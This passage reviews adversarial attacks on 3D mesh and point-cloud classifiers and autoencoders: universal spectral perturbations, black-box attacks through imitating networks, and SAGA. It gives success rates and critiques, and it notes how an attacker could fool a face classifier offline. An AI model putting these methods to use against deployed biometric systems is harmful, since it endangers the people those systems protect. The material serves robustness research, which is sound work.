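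Chen and colleagues chose their attack based on training time. Training on clean bodies took about 15 hours, and training with the fastest one-step gradient attack took 40. Judging by a preliminary test, Carlini–Wagner examples would have made training more than 900 times longer. The researchers also did not need the perturbations to be invisible, because they wanted a network that could handle noisy scans. They did apply a standard filter that removes stray points, so that the network would not train on perturbations that simple preprocessing can catch.

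Adversarial training reduced the error under attack for all four networks they tested. The error, a mean squared distance in units of 10⁻⁴, fell from 105.2 to 19.3 for an existing transformer and from 77.6 to 16.9 for their own network. These improvements are much larger than those on FAUST, which suggests that training on deformed bodies can work when there are enough of them. The protection is still far from complete, since the remaining error was roughly thirty times the 0.6 that both networks had on clean bodies after ordinary training. The main test also used the same type of attack as the training, so it does not show how well the networks would resist a different one.

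Adversarial training for classifiers of deformable meshes seems to have advanced little since 2020. Recent defences mostly concern point clouds of rigid objects. *Towards Robustness in 3D Point Cloud Analysis* (Cengiz, 2025) develops an attack on 3D faces and a defence that cleans up a network's internal features layer by layer, but tests the defence on ModelNet40. *APC* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that point-cloud defences tend to sacrifice either robustness or the ability to transfer.

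*Beyond Defenses* (2026) adds a training penalty that encourages the network's features to agree with the object's intrinsic geometry, and uses no adversarial examples in training. Across five architectures and a range of attacks, this raised accuracy under attack by an average of 20 percentage points on ModelNet40 and 9 on ScanObjectNN, a set of scanned real objects. The penalty might suit a classifier of faces or species better than one of poses, because different poses of the same body are nearly isometric and so have almost the same intrinsic geometry.

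## One spectral perturbation that works on many shapes

An attacker who uses the band-limited method has to solve a new optimisation problem for every shape, and needs the network's parameters each time. Attacking an image classifier can take less computation, because a single pattern of noise, once made, can simply be added to each new photograph. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found patterns that change a network's label for most photographs. They went through 10,000 images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed on an image, they added the smallest extra change that altered the label, then cut the pattern back to a maximum of 10 per pixel. The largest pixel value in an image averages about 250. The finished patterns changed the labels of 78 to 94% of 50,000 unseen photographs, depending on which of six networks they were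 made for.

A universal perturbation is a fixed perturbation that causes misclassification on many different inputs. The same pattern can be added to any photograph of a given size because all images of that size share a grid, so each pixel in the pattern corresponds to the pixel at the same position in every image. In 2021, Rampini and colleagues looked for a similar perturbation for deformable shapes, which present two obstacles.

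The first obstacle is numbering. A displacement lists a movement for each numbered vertex, but vertex 500 may be on an ear in one mesh and a hoof in another, and the meshes may have different numbers of vertices. The second obstacle is that the movements don't turn with the shape, which is a problem even when the numbering agrees, as it does in the original SMAL and CoMA meshes. Suppose a displacement pushes a standing horse's front hoof 5 cm forwards. If the horse turns round, the same displacement pushes the hoof backwards. Rotating the displacement with the horse would correct this, but a galloping horse bends each leg in several places, so every segment would need its own rotation. Even with these rotations, the network might not still give the wrong label.

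### The spectrum as a common space

Rampini and colleagues therefore define the perturbation on the spectrum instead of on the vertices. Every shape has a first, second and third eigenvalue, however many vertices it has and however they are numbered. A change of pose is nearly isometric, so it barely moves the eigenvalues. The perturbation ρ is a list of k numbers, one for each of the first k eigenvalues, and it acts by multiplication:

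λᵢ → λᵢ(1 + ρᵢ).

Multiplication makes the perturbation independent of the shape's size. If a horse's first three non-zero eigenvalues are 20, 30 and 50, and ρ is (0.01, −0.02, 0.02), the altered eigenvalues are 20.2, 29.4 and 51. Doubling the horse's length, height and width quadruples its surface area and divides its eigenvalues by four, giving 5, 7.5 and 12.5. The same ρ turns these into 5.05, 7.35 and 12.75, exactly a quarter of the small horse's altered eigenvalues. If the attacker instead added the original differences of +0.2, −0.6 and +1, the large horse's eigenvalues would change by 4%, −8% and 8%, four times the percentage changes for the small horse.

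The changes in the published examples are about this size. In one attack on horses, ρ changes the first ten eigenvalues by up to about 2%.

### Finding the perturbation

A classifier takes coordinates, so the attacker has to find ρ together with actual deformed shapes that fool the network. Rampini and colleagues give each shape Xᵢ its own smooth displacement Φᵢαᵢ, built from its first b eigenfunctions as in Mariani and colleagues' attack. They then minimise over ρ and all the coefficients αᵢ at once:

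Σᵢ [ ‖σ(Xᵢ)(1 + ρ) − σ(Xᵢ + Φᵢαᵢ)‖² + c · max(Z_true − Z_other, −m) ].

Here σ(X) is the list of the first k eigenvalues of X, Z_true is the logit of the label the network originally gave, and Z_other is the largest logit among the other labels. The first term requires the i-th eigenvalue to change by the same percentage in every shape. One horse may need a shift of the foreleg and another a shift of the neck, but both shifts must have the same relative effect on the spectrum. The second term is an untargeted version of the Carlini–Wagner penalty, and it has no further effect once Z_other exceeds Z_true by a margin m.

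With 15 shapes, b = 20 and k = 60, the problem has 60 unknowns in ρ and 60 coefficients for each shape, 960 in all. A gradient method needs to know how each eigenvalue responds to the coefficients, and a closed formula exists for this. If a small deformation changes the matrix of edge weights by dW and the matrix of vertex areas by dA, an eigenvalue λ with eigenfunction φ changes by

dλ = φᵀ(dW − λ dA)φ,

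provided that φ is scaled so that φᵀAφ = 1 and no other eigenfunction shares the eigenvalue. The software still has to recompute the spectrum of every deformed shape at each step. An average run took 500 steps and about an hour for 15 shapes.

The first term does not ensure that the deformations are small, although Rampini and colleagues expect it to do this as well. They cite a theorem that eigenvalues change continuously as distances on the surface change, which means that a small change in geometry produces a small change in the spectrum. But a large deformation can also produce a small change in the spectrum. A horse can swing a leg a long way, for example, and leave its spectrum almost unchanged. The first term also does not penalise a large ρ. Enlarging every horse by 10% would lower all the non-zero eigenvalues by 17%, but the term would be zero because the eigenvalues would change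 by the same proportion for every horse. The smoothness of the displacement and the margin m do limit the size of the deformations, but only indirectly.

### Recovering a shape from its spectrum

Once ρ is known, an attacker can apply it to a new shape Y in three steps:

1. Compute the first k eigenvalues of Y.
2. Multiply each one by 1 + ρᵢ.
3. Find a deformed version of Y that has the new eigenvalues.

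The third step is a version of a question that the mathematician Mark Kac made famous in 1966, whether one can hear the shape of a drum. A drum's eigenvalues determine the frequencies at which it vibrates, so Kac was asking whether the spectrum determines the shape. In *Isospectralization, or how to hear shape, style, and correspondence*, Cosmo, Ovsjanikov and colleagues (2018) date the first examples of different shapes with the same spectrum to 1964, in high dimensions, and the first such flat polygons to 1992. They argue that these cases are probably rare, and that in practice one can often recover a shape by deforming another until the spectra match. In one demonstration, they deformed an ellipse-like outline to recover a silhouette of Mickey Mouse from 20 eigenvalues.

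A surface in space is harder to recover than a flat outline. Cosmo and colleagues let every vertex move, so recovering a surface with 1,000 vertices means finding 3,000 coordinates from 30 eigenvalues. Because all isometric versions of a surface fit equally well, Cosmo and colleagues added a preference for smooth surfaces with a large volume. An optimiser can also get stuck in one of the matching problem's many local solutions.

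Rampini and colleagues reduce the problem by reusing the smooth displacements. They start from Y, hold ρ fixed, drop the classifier term, and search only for the coefficients of the first 20 eigenfunctions. This gives 60 unknowns, the same as the number of target eigenvalues. The equations are non-linear, so the solution may still not be unique, but there is far less freedom than with 3,000 unknowns and 30 eigenvalues. Starting from Y also favours solutions close to Y in the same pose.

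In one example, the joint optimisation had moved an animal's foreleg, and Rampini and colleagues tried both approaches to recover the movement from the altered spectrum alone. Cosmo and colleagues' method matched the eigenvalues well but produced the wrong deformation, while the smooth search recovered the moved foreleg almost exactly.

The recovery does not use the classifier, but the recovered shapes tend to fool it. As the optimiser brought the spectrum closer to its target, the classifier's score for the true label also fell relative to its scores for other labels. An attacker therefore needs the network's parameters to find ρ but not to apply it.

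### Results on animals and faces

For each attack, Rampini and colleagues drew 15 random test shapes from a single class, such as 15 horses or 15 scans of one person's face. They attacked a Chebyshev mesh network and PointNet on both SMAL and CoMA. For comparison, they also attacked the mesh network using a separate displacement for each shape instead of a shared ρ.

| Dataset and network | Attack | Success rate | Average displacement (L2) | Curvature distortion |
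|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAL, mesh network | Separate | 100% | 0.077 | 2.91 |
| SMAL, mesh network | Universal | 100% | 0.090 | 2.49 |
| SMAL, PointNet | Universal | 93.3% | 0.059 | 1.31 |
| CoMA, mesh network | Separate | 91.7% | 0.0017 | 1.61 |
| CoMA, mesh network | Universal | 91.7% | 0.0028 | 2.30 |
| CoMA, PointNet | Universal | 100% | 0.0069 | 5.71 |

Rampini and colleagues conclude that universality slightly lowers the attack's success rate and requires a stronger deformation. But success did not drop on either dataset for the mesh network, the only one attacked both with and without universality. Displacement rose by 17% on animals and 65% on faces, while curvature distortion rose by 43% on faces and fell slightly on animals. They also list Mariani and colleagues' results beside their own, but those come from targeted attacks, which are harder.

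The displacements on animals are large. If the shapes have unit surface area, as in Mariani and colleagues' experiments, 0.090 corresponds to about 20 cm on a horse with 5 m² of skin. The network is still wrong, however, if people still see a horse after a movement of that size. On a head with a surface of 0.15 m², the mesh network's 0.0028 would be only about 1 mm, too little to make one person look like another. There is some reason to check whether perturbed shapes still look like their original class, because the spectrum is largely insensitive to pose and so mainly reflects proportions, which distinguish one species or person from another. Rampini and colleagues offer pictures as evidence but do not compare ρ with the natural differences between classes.

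The success rates in the table are also weaker evidence about ρ than they seem, because they come from the 15 shapes in the joint optimisation, where the adversarial term acted on every shape directly. A success rate of 100% shows that each animal has an adversarial deformation with roughly the same effect on the spectrum, but not that ρ alone is enough to produce one.

Unseen shapes are the better test, because the attacker deforms them to match the altered spectrum without using the classifier. PointNet misclassified 80.8% of new CoMA faces of the same person deformed this way, and the mesh network misclassified 49.2%. Both networks normally misclassify about 1% of faces, so ρ clearly transfers to new scans. The gap between the networks is harder to interpret, because the attack on PointNet moved the original 15 faces about two and a half times as far as the attack on the mesh network did,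 and a larger perturbation should transfer better whichever network it was made for.

The number of eigenvalues matters a great deal. In a supplementary test on CoMA, Rampini and colleagues found each perturbation on 15 faces and applied it to ten new ones:

| Eigenvalues (k) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on new faces | 12% | 56% | 61% | 80% | 78% | 49% | 17% |

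They attribute the decline after k = 60 to the difficulty of matching so many eigenvalues at once, and the matching error does roughly double between k = 60 and k = 100. Poor matching can't explain the failures at low k, since the error at k = 10 was about the same as at k = 40. A more likely reason is that ten eigenvalues constrain the shape too little, so many smooth deformations match them, and most of those are harmless.

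### Other meshes and point clouds

A perturbation defined on the spectrum should not depend on how the surface is divided into triangles. To test this, Rampini and colleagues repeated the universal attack on PointNet with their coarser, separately remeshed SMAL animals. The attack succeeded up to 94% of the time with an average curvature distortion of 0.80, compared with 93.3% and 1.31 on the original meshes.

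They describe this as an improvement and attribute it to the smaller number of points that PointNet receives. The difference in success is negligible. The lower distortion may partly reflect a weaker classifier, because remeshing alone had already lowered PointNet's accuracy by about six percentage points. Coarser meshes also represent less of the fine bending that curvature distortion measures. The test does establish that the joint optimisation works on shapes with different numbers of vertices and no map between them, which an attack that lists vertex movements could not do.

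Rampini and colleagues show their point cloud results only in pictures and report no success rate for them. In one example, they found a perturbation on 15 face meshes and transferred it to a point cloud of the same person in a new pose, and PointNet misidentified the result. In another, they applied one perturbation to two faces, each represented as both a mesh and a point cloud, and the two versions of each face deformed in nearly the same way. They had strengthened that attack to make the similarity visible.

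### Why average displacement is a poor measure

Rampini and colleagues also varied b and k to see how smoothness affects the attack on PointNet. With k fixed at 60, they obtained these results on animals:

| Eigenfunctions (b) | Success rate | Average displacement (L2) | Curvature distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 86.7% | 0.083 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 93.3% | 0.074 | 1.35 |
| 30 | 98.3% | 0.070 | 2.16 |

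As b grows, the average displacement falls by 16% while curvature distortion nearly doubles. The attack at b = 30 is therefore the least noticeable of the three by average displacement but the most noticeable by curvature distortion. As in Mariani and colleagues' bandwidth test, a smoother displacement has to move more of the animal, while a rougher one can make a dent. A dent adds little to an average over all vertices, although people would probably find it more disturbing than a slight turn of the whole neck. Rampini and colleagues conclude that L2 is probably not a good measure of noticeability on deformable shapes.

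The pattern is the same at k = 45, where displacement falls from 0.087 to 0.065 as curvature distortion rises from 1.31 to 2.03. At k = 90 the displacement hardly changes (0.070, 0.075 and 0.072), but curvature distortion more than triples. In all three cases, L2 does not reflect the clear increase in curvature distortion.

This shows that the measures disagree, and only human judgments could settle which is closer to perception. The argument against L2 is still strong for deformable shapes, because L2 counts ordinary movement as distortion. When a horse lowers its head, for example, the displacement is large but the horse looks normal. Curvature distortion has the same fault to a lesser degree, since bending a knee changes the mean curvature around the joint.

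Attacks on point clouds have developed similarly. According to *PWAVEP* (2026), early methods adapted directly from images often left conspicuous points floating off the surface, and later ones turned to surface geometry. *EIA* (2025) concentrates its perturbations near edges for the same reason that Kang and colleagues' mesh attack favours intricate areas. Averages that weight every point equally, including averages of curvature changes, can't reflect where on the surface a change falls.

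### How universal the attack is

The perturbation is universal in a much narrower sense than universal perturbations for images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' patterns work across 1,000 classes, and a pattern computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled one network on more than 30% of unseen photographs. Rampini and colleagues compute a separate ρ for each class, so an attacker must know that a shape is a horse before choosing the horse perturbation, and needs five perturbations to cover the five SMAL families.

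They could not find a single ρ that worked on both faces and animals. They attribute this to the very different spectra of the two kinds of shape and suggest that a learned representation might serve better as a common space. They report no result for a single ρ for horses, cows and dogs, which would be an intermediate case between one class and a mixture of faces and animals.

Using ρ also takes more work than adding a pattern to a photograph. Each new shape needs its own search for a deformation, which recalculates the eigenvalues at every step. The shapes share a target for this search, but their vertices move differently. A trained network might replace the search, though Ben-Shlomo and Men's generator failed on unseen bodies, which is discouraging.

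The remaining advantage is that the attacker no longer needs access to the classifier. Someone who once had access to it for an hour could later attack new scans of the same person offline. The 80.8% success rate against PointNet makes this a real threat to a face classifier, if the attacker can also submit altered scans.

Rampini and colleagues do not report two comparisons that would help to show how much of this is due to the spectrum. The first is a random ρ of the same size, which would show how often any smooth deformation of that strength fools the network. The second is a plain displacement added to every face of the same person. The usual objections to reusing a displacement are weakest for CoMA faces, because they share their vertex numbering and a change of expression rotates most of the head very little. The case for the spectral method is clearer on animals, whose limbs take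 up very different positions, but Rampini and colleagues measured transfer rates only for faces.

### Universal attacks on 3D data since then

When they presented their attack, Rampini and colleagues wrote that universal perturbations had been demonstrated only for images. This was true of perturbations to an existing surface, but *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (Tu, Ren and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced a universal adversarial object. Placed on the roof of any car, the object hid the car from LiDAR (laser-scanning) detectors 80% of the time. Adding an object does not require matching one surface to another, because the attacker needs only a place to put it.

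Later universal attacks have mostly followed this route or returned to images. *One Noise to Rule Them All* (2024) finds a single noise pattern that fools a classifier on pictures of an object from many viewpoints. The pictures share a pixel grid, which the objects lack. Published universal attacks on point clouds were still so scarce in late 2025 that Gao, Chang and colleagues built several of their own to test a defence in *Segments-aware universal adversarial perturbations purification on 3D point cloud classifiers* (2025). They computed each attack from 1,000 training shapes and let it add 102 points to a cloud of 1,024. One version, based on an automatic form of projected gradient descent, reduced the accuracy of undefended networks almost to zero on two collections of mainly rigid objects.

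Gao and colleagues' defence searches for the parts of a shape that most influence the network, copies them onto clean shapes, and deletes any part that repeatedly causes those shapes to be misclassified. Against the attack just described, the better-defended networks recovered to roughly 70 to 80% accuracy. The method suits attacks that add a cluster of points, because the cluster still causes misclassification when copied onto other shapes. It would probably do little against a spectral perturbation, which displaces the whole surface of every shape differently and so leaves no separate part to delete.

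Training on universal perturbations is another possible defence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained an image classifier using a pool of ten such perturbations. A newly computed perturbation then fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before retraining. Rampini and colleagues did not test a defence, so we don't know whether this one would work better on deformable shapes.

Recent attacks on rigid objects use something close to the suggested learned common space. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) encodes each point cloud as 384 numbers, describes it as a mixture of prototypes for its class, and perturbs the prototypes along a few shared directions. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) also perturbs an encoded form of the shape, based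 on its medial axis, a kind of internal skeleton. Both attacks are designed to transfer between networks, rather than between shapes as a universal perturbation does. Tang and colleagues still run 2,000 optimisation steps for every input, and the directions they find are specific to that input. A learned representation that lets one fixed perturbation work on both a horse and a face does not yet seem to exist.

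## Attacking mesh classifiers with access only to their predictions

The smooth attack needs the classifier's parameters for every shape, and the universal attack needs them to find ρ. An attacker who can only submit meshes and see the predictions has no access to the classifier's gradients. In 2022, Belder and colleagues instead trained a second network to reproduce the predictions, then attacked that network. They tested the method on MeshCNN, MeshWalker, PD-MeshNet, which computes features for both edges and faces, and MeshNet, which takes each triangle as its basic unit.

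### The imitating network

The attacker submits every mesh in the victim's training set and records the full list of class probabilities for each. These lists replace the true labels as training targets for the second network, which Belder and colleagues call the imitating network. Suppose the victim gives a gorilla mesh probabilities of 0.7 for "gorilla", 0.2 for "man" and 0.1 for "alien". Unlike the true label, "gorilla", this list also shows which wrong answers are nearest.

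The training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the victim's probabilities p and the imitating network's probabilities q:

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

If the imitating network assigns the same gorilla probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.085. The loss is zero only when both networks give identical probabilities, so training pushes the imitating network to match all of the victim's probabilities, not just the highest.

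The imitating network has almost the same design as MeshWalker, whichever classifier it copies. Like MeshWalker, it processes a mesh along random walks that avoid vertices already visited. With Lahav and Tal's default settings, a walk visits 40% of the vertices, or about 100 of the 250 on a SHREC11 mesh. Belder and colleagues chose this design partly because its inputs are vertices, so its gradients translate directly into movements of the surface.

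### One round of the attack

All the gradients come from the imitating network. Each round has five steps:

1. Draw a random walk on the current mesh.
2. Run the imitating network on the walk, and stop if it predicts the wrong class. (In practice the attack stops only after several wrong predictions.)
3. Otherwise, compute the KL divergence between the prediction and the true label, written as a probability of 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest.
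4. Compute the gradient of this loss for each vertex on the walk.
5. Move each of these vertices by 0.01 times its gradient, in the direction that makes the true class less probable.

The next round starts from the altered mesh and draws a new walk.

When the true label replaces the victim's probabilities, the KL divergence reduces to −log q, where q is the probability the imitating network gives the true class. It rises from 0.69 when q is 0.5 to 2.3 when q is 0.1. The attack must therefore move the vertices along the gradient to make the true class less probable. Belder and colleagues describe the vertices as moving against the gradient, which for this loss would make the true class more probable.

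The sign method moves every coordinate by the same amount, whereas this attack moves influential vertices more than others. The random walks spread the changes over the rest of the surface. If the attack altered only the most distinctive region, it might flatten a camel's hump, and people would then hesitate to call the shape a camel. The small factor of 0.01 makes triangles less likely to pass through one another. However, the method neither requires neighbouring vertices to move together nor limits the total displacement.

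### Results on SHREC11 and ModelNet40

Belder and colleagues altered the test meshes using the imitating networks and then ran them through the original classifiers:

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHREC11 | MeshWalker | 98.6% | 16.0% |
| SHREC11 | MeshCNN | 98.6% | 14.8% |
| SHREC11 | PD-MeshNet | 99.7% | 18.3% |
| ModelNet40 | MeshWalker | 92.3% | 10.1% |
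| ModelNet40 | MeshNet | 91.9% | 12.0% |

On SHREC11, MeshWalker did slightly better than MeshCNN under attack, even though the imitator shares MeshWalker's design. The walk-based imitator can evidently learn enough about a network that works on edges to attack it.

As a control, they perturbed 30% of the vertices at random, which lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3%. This is a weak control. They took the perturbation from earlier work on mesh classifiers, and in Lahav and Tal's version each chosen vertex shifts towards one of its neighbours. This slides the vertex along the surface, which changes the triangles more than the shape. Random displacements of the same size as the attack's would have been a fairer test.

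A comparison with a white-box attack is also hard to interpret. When Belder and colleagues attacked MeshNet using its own gradients, they needed 8% more displacement than the black-box attack to cause the same proportion of errors. But MeshNet's gradients apply to the centres of triangles, so they had to average over the surrounding triangles to move each vertex. This averaging may explain the extra displacement, so the result doesn't show that access to the parameters is no help.

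They also compare their 12.0% on MeshNet with the 25.5% reported by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) in *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud*. They describe the earlier attack as white-box, but Zhang and colleagues had even less access to MeshNet, because they did not use its predictions to build the attack. They sampled points from the surface of each mesh, used the gradients of a point-cloud classifier to move the vertices, and penalised rough surfaces. They gave MeshNet only the finished meshes. Meshes made with DGCNN lowered MeshNet's accuracy the most, and those made with three other point-cloud networks left it at 27 to 31%. An attacker can therefore do considerable harm to a mesh classifier by using a point-cloud classifier as a substitute.

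The table cannot show whether deformable shapes are easier to attack than rigid ones. The attack is the same on both datasets, but MeshWalker is the only network listed for both, and its accuracy fell by about 82 percentage points on each. The datasets also have different classes and different numbers of training meshes per class (16 for SHREC11 and an average of about 246 for ModelNet40). SHREC11 isn't purely deformable, since it includes lamps and laptops.

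The result also depends on how far the vertices may move. Kang and colleagues re-ran the attack in 2024 with their own L2 limit of 0.02. MeshNet's accuracy then fell only from 92.0% to 77.3% on Manifold40, the repaired version of ModelNet40, while MeshCNN's still fell from 99.2% to 26.7% on SHREC11. RIMeshGNN, a network designed to ignore rotation, lost 72 points on SHREC11 and 13 on Manifold40. ExMeshCNN, which uses distances along the surface among its inputs, lost 18 and 11. Even under the same limit, the gap between the datasets varies greatly between networks.

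### What viewers noticed

Mariani and colleagues and Rampini and colleagues relied on pictures to argue that people would still recognise their altered shapes. Belder and colleagues asked people. Their 79 participants each saw between 44 and 62 pairs of SHREC11 meshes, one original and one altered, in random order. For each pair they chose one of three answers:

- both meshes belong to the original class (69% of answers);
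- one belongs to the original class and the other to the class that the network predicted (4%);
- one mesh is noisy compared with the other (27%).

The 4% figure matters most, because it means people very rarely agreed with the network's mistake. The attack therefore meets the main condition for an adversarial example.

The study is less informative about whether people noticed the change. Someone who saw a difference but still recognised a gorilla in both meshes could reasonably choose the first answer, so people noticed at least 27% of the time. But an operator checking scans would not normally have the original for comparison, so a change would be harder to spot. The paper describes the study as covering all the meshes of SHREC11, but an average of 53 viewers per result implies only 66 to 92 different meshes.

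Participants found animals and people the most convincing, and more often found man-made objects such as scissors, lamps and laptops noisy. These objects have straight edges and sharp corners, where even a small shift is visible. The scissors had the worst result, although their average displacement of about 0.15 was no larger than the flamingos' (0.15 to 0.17). This is direct human evidence that L2 is a poor guide to what people notice, which Rampini and colleagues suspected based on curvature.

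### Which body parts each network relied on

Because influential vertices move most, the altered meshes give some indication of which regions each classifier depends on. Belder and colleagues illustrate this with a gorilla:

| Network | Most altered regions | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| MeshWalker | Head, belly, right hand | Alien |
| PD-MeshNet | Head, belly, left hand, lower leg | Horse |
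| MeshCNN | Head, belly, right hand, lower leg | Armadillo |

On an octopus mesh, the attack on MeshCNN mainly changed the tip of the head, the attack on PD-MeshNet spread its changes over the head in a different pattern, and the attack on MeshWalker also changed the arms. Belder and colleagues suggest that maps of these changes could help designers understand and strengthen their networks.

However, the maps come from the imitating networks, which can reproduce a victim's probabilities without relying on the same regions. The paper doesn't report testing this by altering only the gorilla's hands, then only its back, and comparing the effects on the real classifier. With only one gorilla and one octopus, it is also unclear whether MeshWalker generally depends on right hands or whether this gorilla's right hand was unusual.

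### How much access the attack needs

Belder and colleagues do not state how many queries their attack needs. The imitating network needs one list of probabilities per training mesh, which implies 480 queries for SHREC11 and 9,843 for ModelNet40. The attacker can then alter any number of meshes without querying the victim again.

The attack needs few queries, but the attacker must know a lot about the victim classifier. The imitating network trains on the same meshes as the victim, which a company would be unlikely to publish, and simplifies them in the same way, so the attacker must know that procedure too. The victim must also return a probability for every class. Liu and Hu (2025), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, object that real 3D applications do not reveal their logits to users, and they work on attacks that use only the final label. An imitating network could also learn from final labels,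 but it would lose the information about which other classes were likely, and Belder and colleagues do not test how much this would weaken the attack.

Withholding the probabilities may not help the victim much, because meshes made for one classifier often fool another. Belder and colleagues tried every combination on SHREC11. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

| Imitating network trained on | MeshCNN | PD-MeshNet | MeshWalker |
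|---|---|---|---|
| MeshCNN | 14.8% | 39.2% | 49.2% |
| PD-MeshNet | 15.0% | 18.3% | 55.8% |
| MeshWalker | 51.0% | 32.5% | 16.0% |

They emphasise that each network did worst against its own imitator. But MeshCNN's imitator reduced MeshCNN's accuracy by only 0.2 points more than PD-MeshNet's imitator did, a difference of less than one mesh in a test set of 120. Even the least successful pairing of imitator and network cut accuracy by more than 40 points.

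Kang and colleagues' re-run further weakens the case for tailoring the imitator to the victim. With the displacement limit in place, an imitator of MeshCNN lowered PD-MeshNet's accuracy to 22.5%, while PD-MeshNet's own imitator lowered it only to 29.2%. RIMeshGNN also did worse against MeshCNN's imitator (28.3%) than against its own (33.3%). In another test, a MeshWalker trained on the true labels fell to 30.8% accuracy when attacked through the imitator of MeshCNN. An attacker with suitable training meshes could therefore train their own MeshCNN, imitate it, and never query the victim, so keeping the training data secret may matter more than hiding the probabilities.

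### Transfer attacks since 2022

Kang and colleagues designed their own attack to transfer between mesh classifiers. Their substitute is again based on MeshWalker, but some of its layers draw their weights from a learned distribution each time it runs. A perturbation then has to work for many slightly different networks, so it should depend less on the quirks of any one. On SHREC11 this lowered the remaining accuracy from 25.0% to 20.0% for RIMeshGNN and from 81.7% to 77.5% for ExMeshCNN. For PD-MeshNet it fell from 19.2% to 18.3%, a difference of one mesh.

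ExMeshCNN was the exception in these experiments, keeping at least 77% accuracy on SHREC11 against all six attacks. Kang and colleagues attribute this to its richer inputs, which combine distances along the surface with the geometry of the faces. It may well be more robust, but every attack relied on a substitute model based on MeshWalker. If ExMeshCNN resisted them only because it depends on different features from MeshWalker, an attacker with access to ExMeshCNN's parameters could still find perturbations that work. Its advantage also disappeared on Manifold40, where MeshNet and RIMeshGNN resisted Belder and colleagues' attack about as well.

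SubdivNet was also fairly robust, with 64.2% accuracy against Belder and colleagues' attack and 62.5% against Kang and colleagues'. The network accepts only meshes with a special regular structure, so the researchers had to rebuild each adversarial mesh before submitting it, which may have removed part of the perturbation. If so, remeshing every input would be an easy defence, though an attacker who expected it could include the remeshing in the optimisation.

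No new black-box attack on mesh classifiers seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, and research on transfer attacks has continued mainly on point clouds of rigid objects. In *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, Pang and colleagues (2025) observe that different architectures rely on similar features to classify a point cloud. Their attack corrupts those features first and uses no information about the target classifier.

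Transfer rates between point-cloud networks can still be low. *Topo-ADV* (2026) reports that 21.2% of its attacks transferred from DGCNN to PointNet and 22.9% in the other direction, compared with 21.3% and 24.8% for the best earlier method it tested. The mesh attacks on SHREC11 mostly transferred far better, but they used coarse meshes of about 500 triangles and targeted classifiers trained on only 480 examples. Nobody appears to have repeated them on detailed scans of faces or bodies, so it is unclear how well they would transfer there.

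## Autoencoders as targets and as filters

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a few numbers. Autoencoders can store meshes compactly or clean up noisy scans. *SAGA* (Stolik, Lang and Avidan, 2022) attacks an autoencoder that reduces the 11,667 coordinates of a SMAL animal to 30 numbers and then rebuilds the mesh. The attack alters a source shape, such as a horse, so that the autoencoder rebuilds it as a chosen target, such as a leopard. The altered source should still look the same to a person.

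The attack doesn't use a classifier. It minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖X̂ᵢ − Tᵢ‖² + penalties for changing the source,

where X̂ is the autoencoder's output and T is the target mesh. For each source, Stolik and colleagues pick the target-class mesh whose vertices are closest to it. With randomly chosen targets, the curvature distortion of the altered animals rose from 7.78 to 11.95.

### One basis for every shape

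Mariani and colleagues' attack needs the eigenfunctions of every shape it alters, which take time to compute. Stolik and colleagues instead use one shared basis for a whole dataset:

Φ_shared = Σᵢ γᵢΦᵢ.

Each Φᵢ contains the first 3,000 eigenfunctions of one sample mesh, with 35 samples for faces and 13 for animals. An optimiser chooses the weights γᵢ so that the combined basis can rebuild all the samples accurately. The coordinates of any mesh in the dataset are then X = Φ_shared A, where least squares gives the coefficients A. This works only because the vertices are numbered the same way in every mesh.

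The shared basis is probably less of a mixture than the formula suggests. The optimiser starts with a weight of 1 on the first sample and 0 on the rest, then takes 50 steps of about 0.00001 each. No weight can move much more than 0.0005, so the result is almost exactly the basis of one face or one animal. This may be an advantage, because eigenfunctions have arbitrary signs and could cancel in a real average. The basis still represents the other shapes well, with an error about 50 times smaller than the autoencoder's on faces and 1,000 times smaller on animals.

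Sharing the basis cut the time per attack from 29.3 to 2.4 seconds on faces and from 39.1 to 13.2 seconds on animals. It also made the attack more noticeable, with curvature distortion 34% higher on faces and 46% higher on animals than when each shape had its own basis.

### Perturbations and penalties

The attack changes only the first k rows of A. On faces it adds a perturbation, and on animals it multiplies by one:

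- additive: Aᵢ → Aᵢ + Bᵢ
- multiplicative: Aᵢ → Aᵢ(1 + Bᵢ)

In the multiplicative version, setting B to 0.01 changes a coefficient of 50 by 0.5 and a coefficient of 0.2 by 0.002, so the large coefficients, which describe the overall shape, change most. Stolik and colleagues chose this version for animals because species differ from one another more than faces do, and because they wanted to refine the perturbation gradually.

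They describe the perturbations as low-frequency, but the limit is loose. They used k = 500 for faces, about 13% of the available frequencies, and k = 2,000 for animals, just over half. By Weyl's law, the finest patterns have half-waves of about 1.5 cm on a head and 4.4 cm on a horse, compared with 5.4 cm and 31 cm at Mariani and colleagues' k = 40. Patterns this fine can produce bumps and dents, so the attack also needs penalties:

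| Penalty | What it compares with the source | What it protects | Used on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | Each vertex's offset from the average of its neighbours | Local smoothness | Both |
| Edge | The length of every edge | Against stretching and swelling | Both |
| Area | Each vertex's position, with more weight where triangles are small | Detail in finely meshed, curved regions | Faces |
| Normal | The direction each triangle faces | Against sharp creases | Animals |

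When Stolik and colleagues tested each penalty separately on faces, curvature distortion was 10.99 with the Laplacian penalty, 19.91 with the edge penalty and 54.31 with the area penalty. The edge penalty, like Mariani and colleagues' pairwise term, barely restrains movement perpendicular to the surface. Using all three penalties gave a distortion of 12.74. Dropping the area penalty reduced this to 11.09 and brought the output closer to the target, so the argument for keeping the penalty depends on how the faces look.

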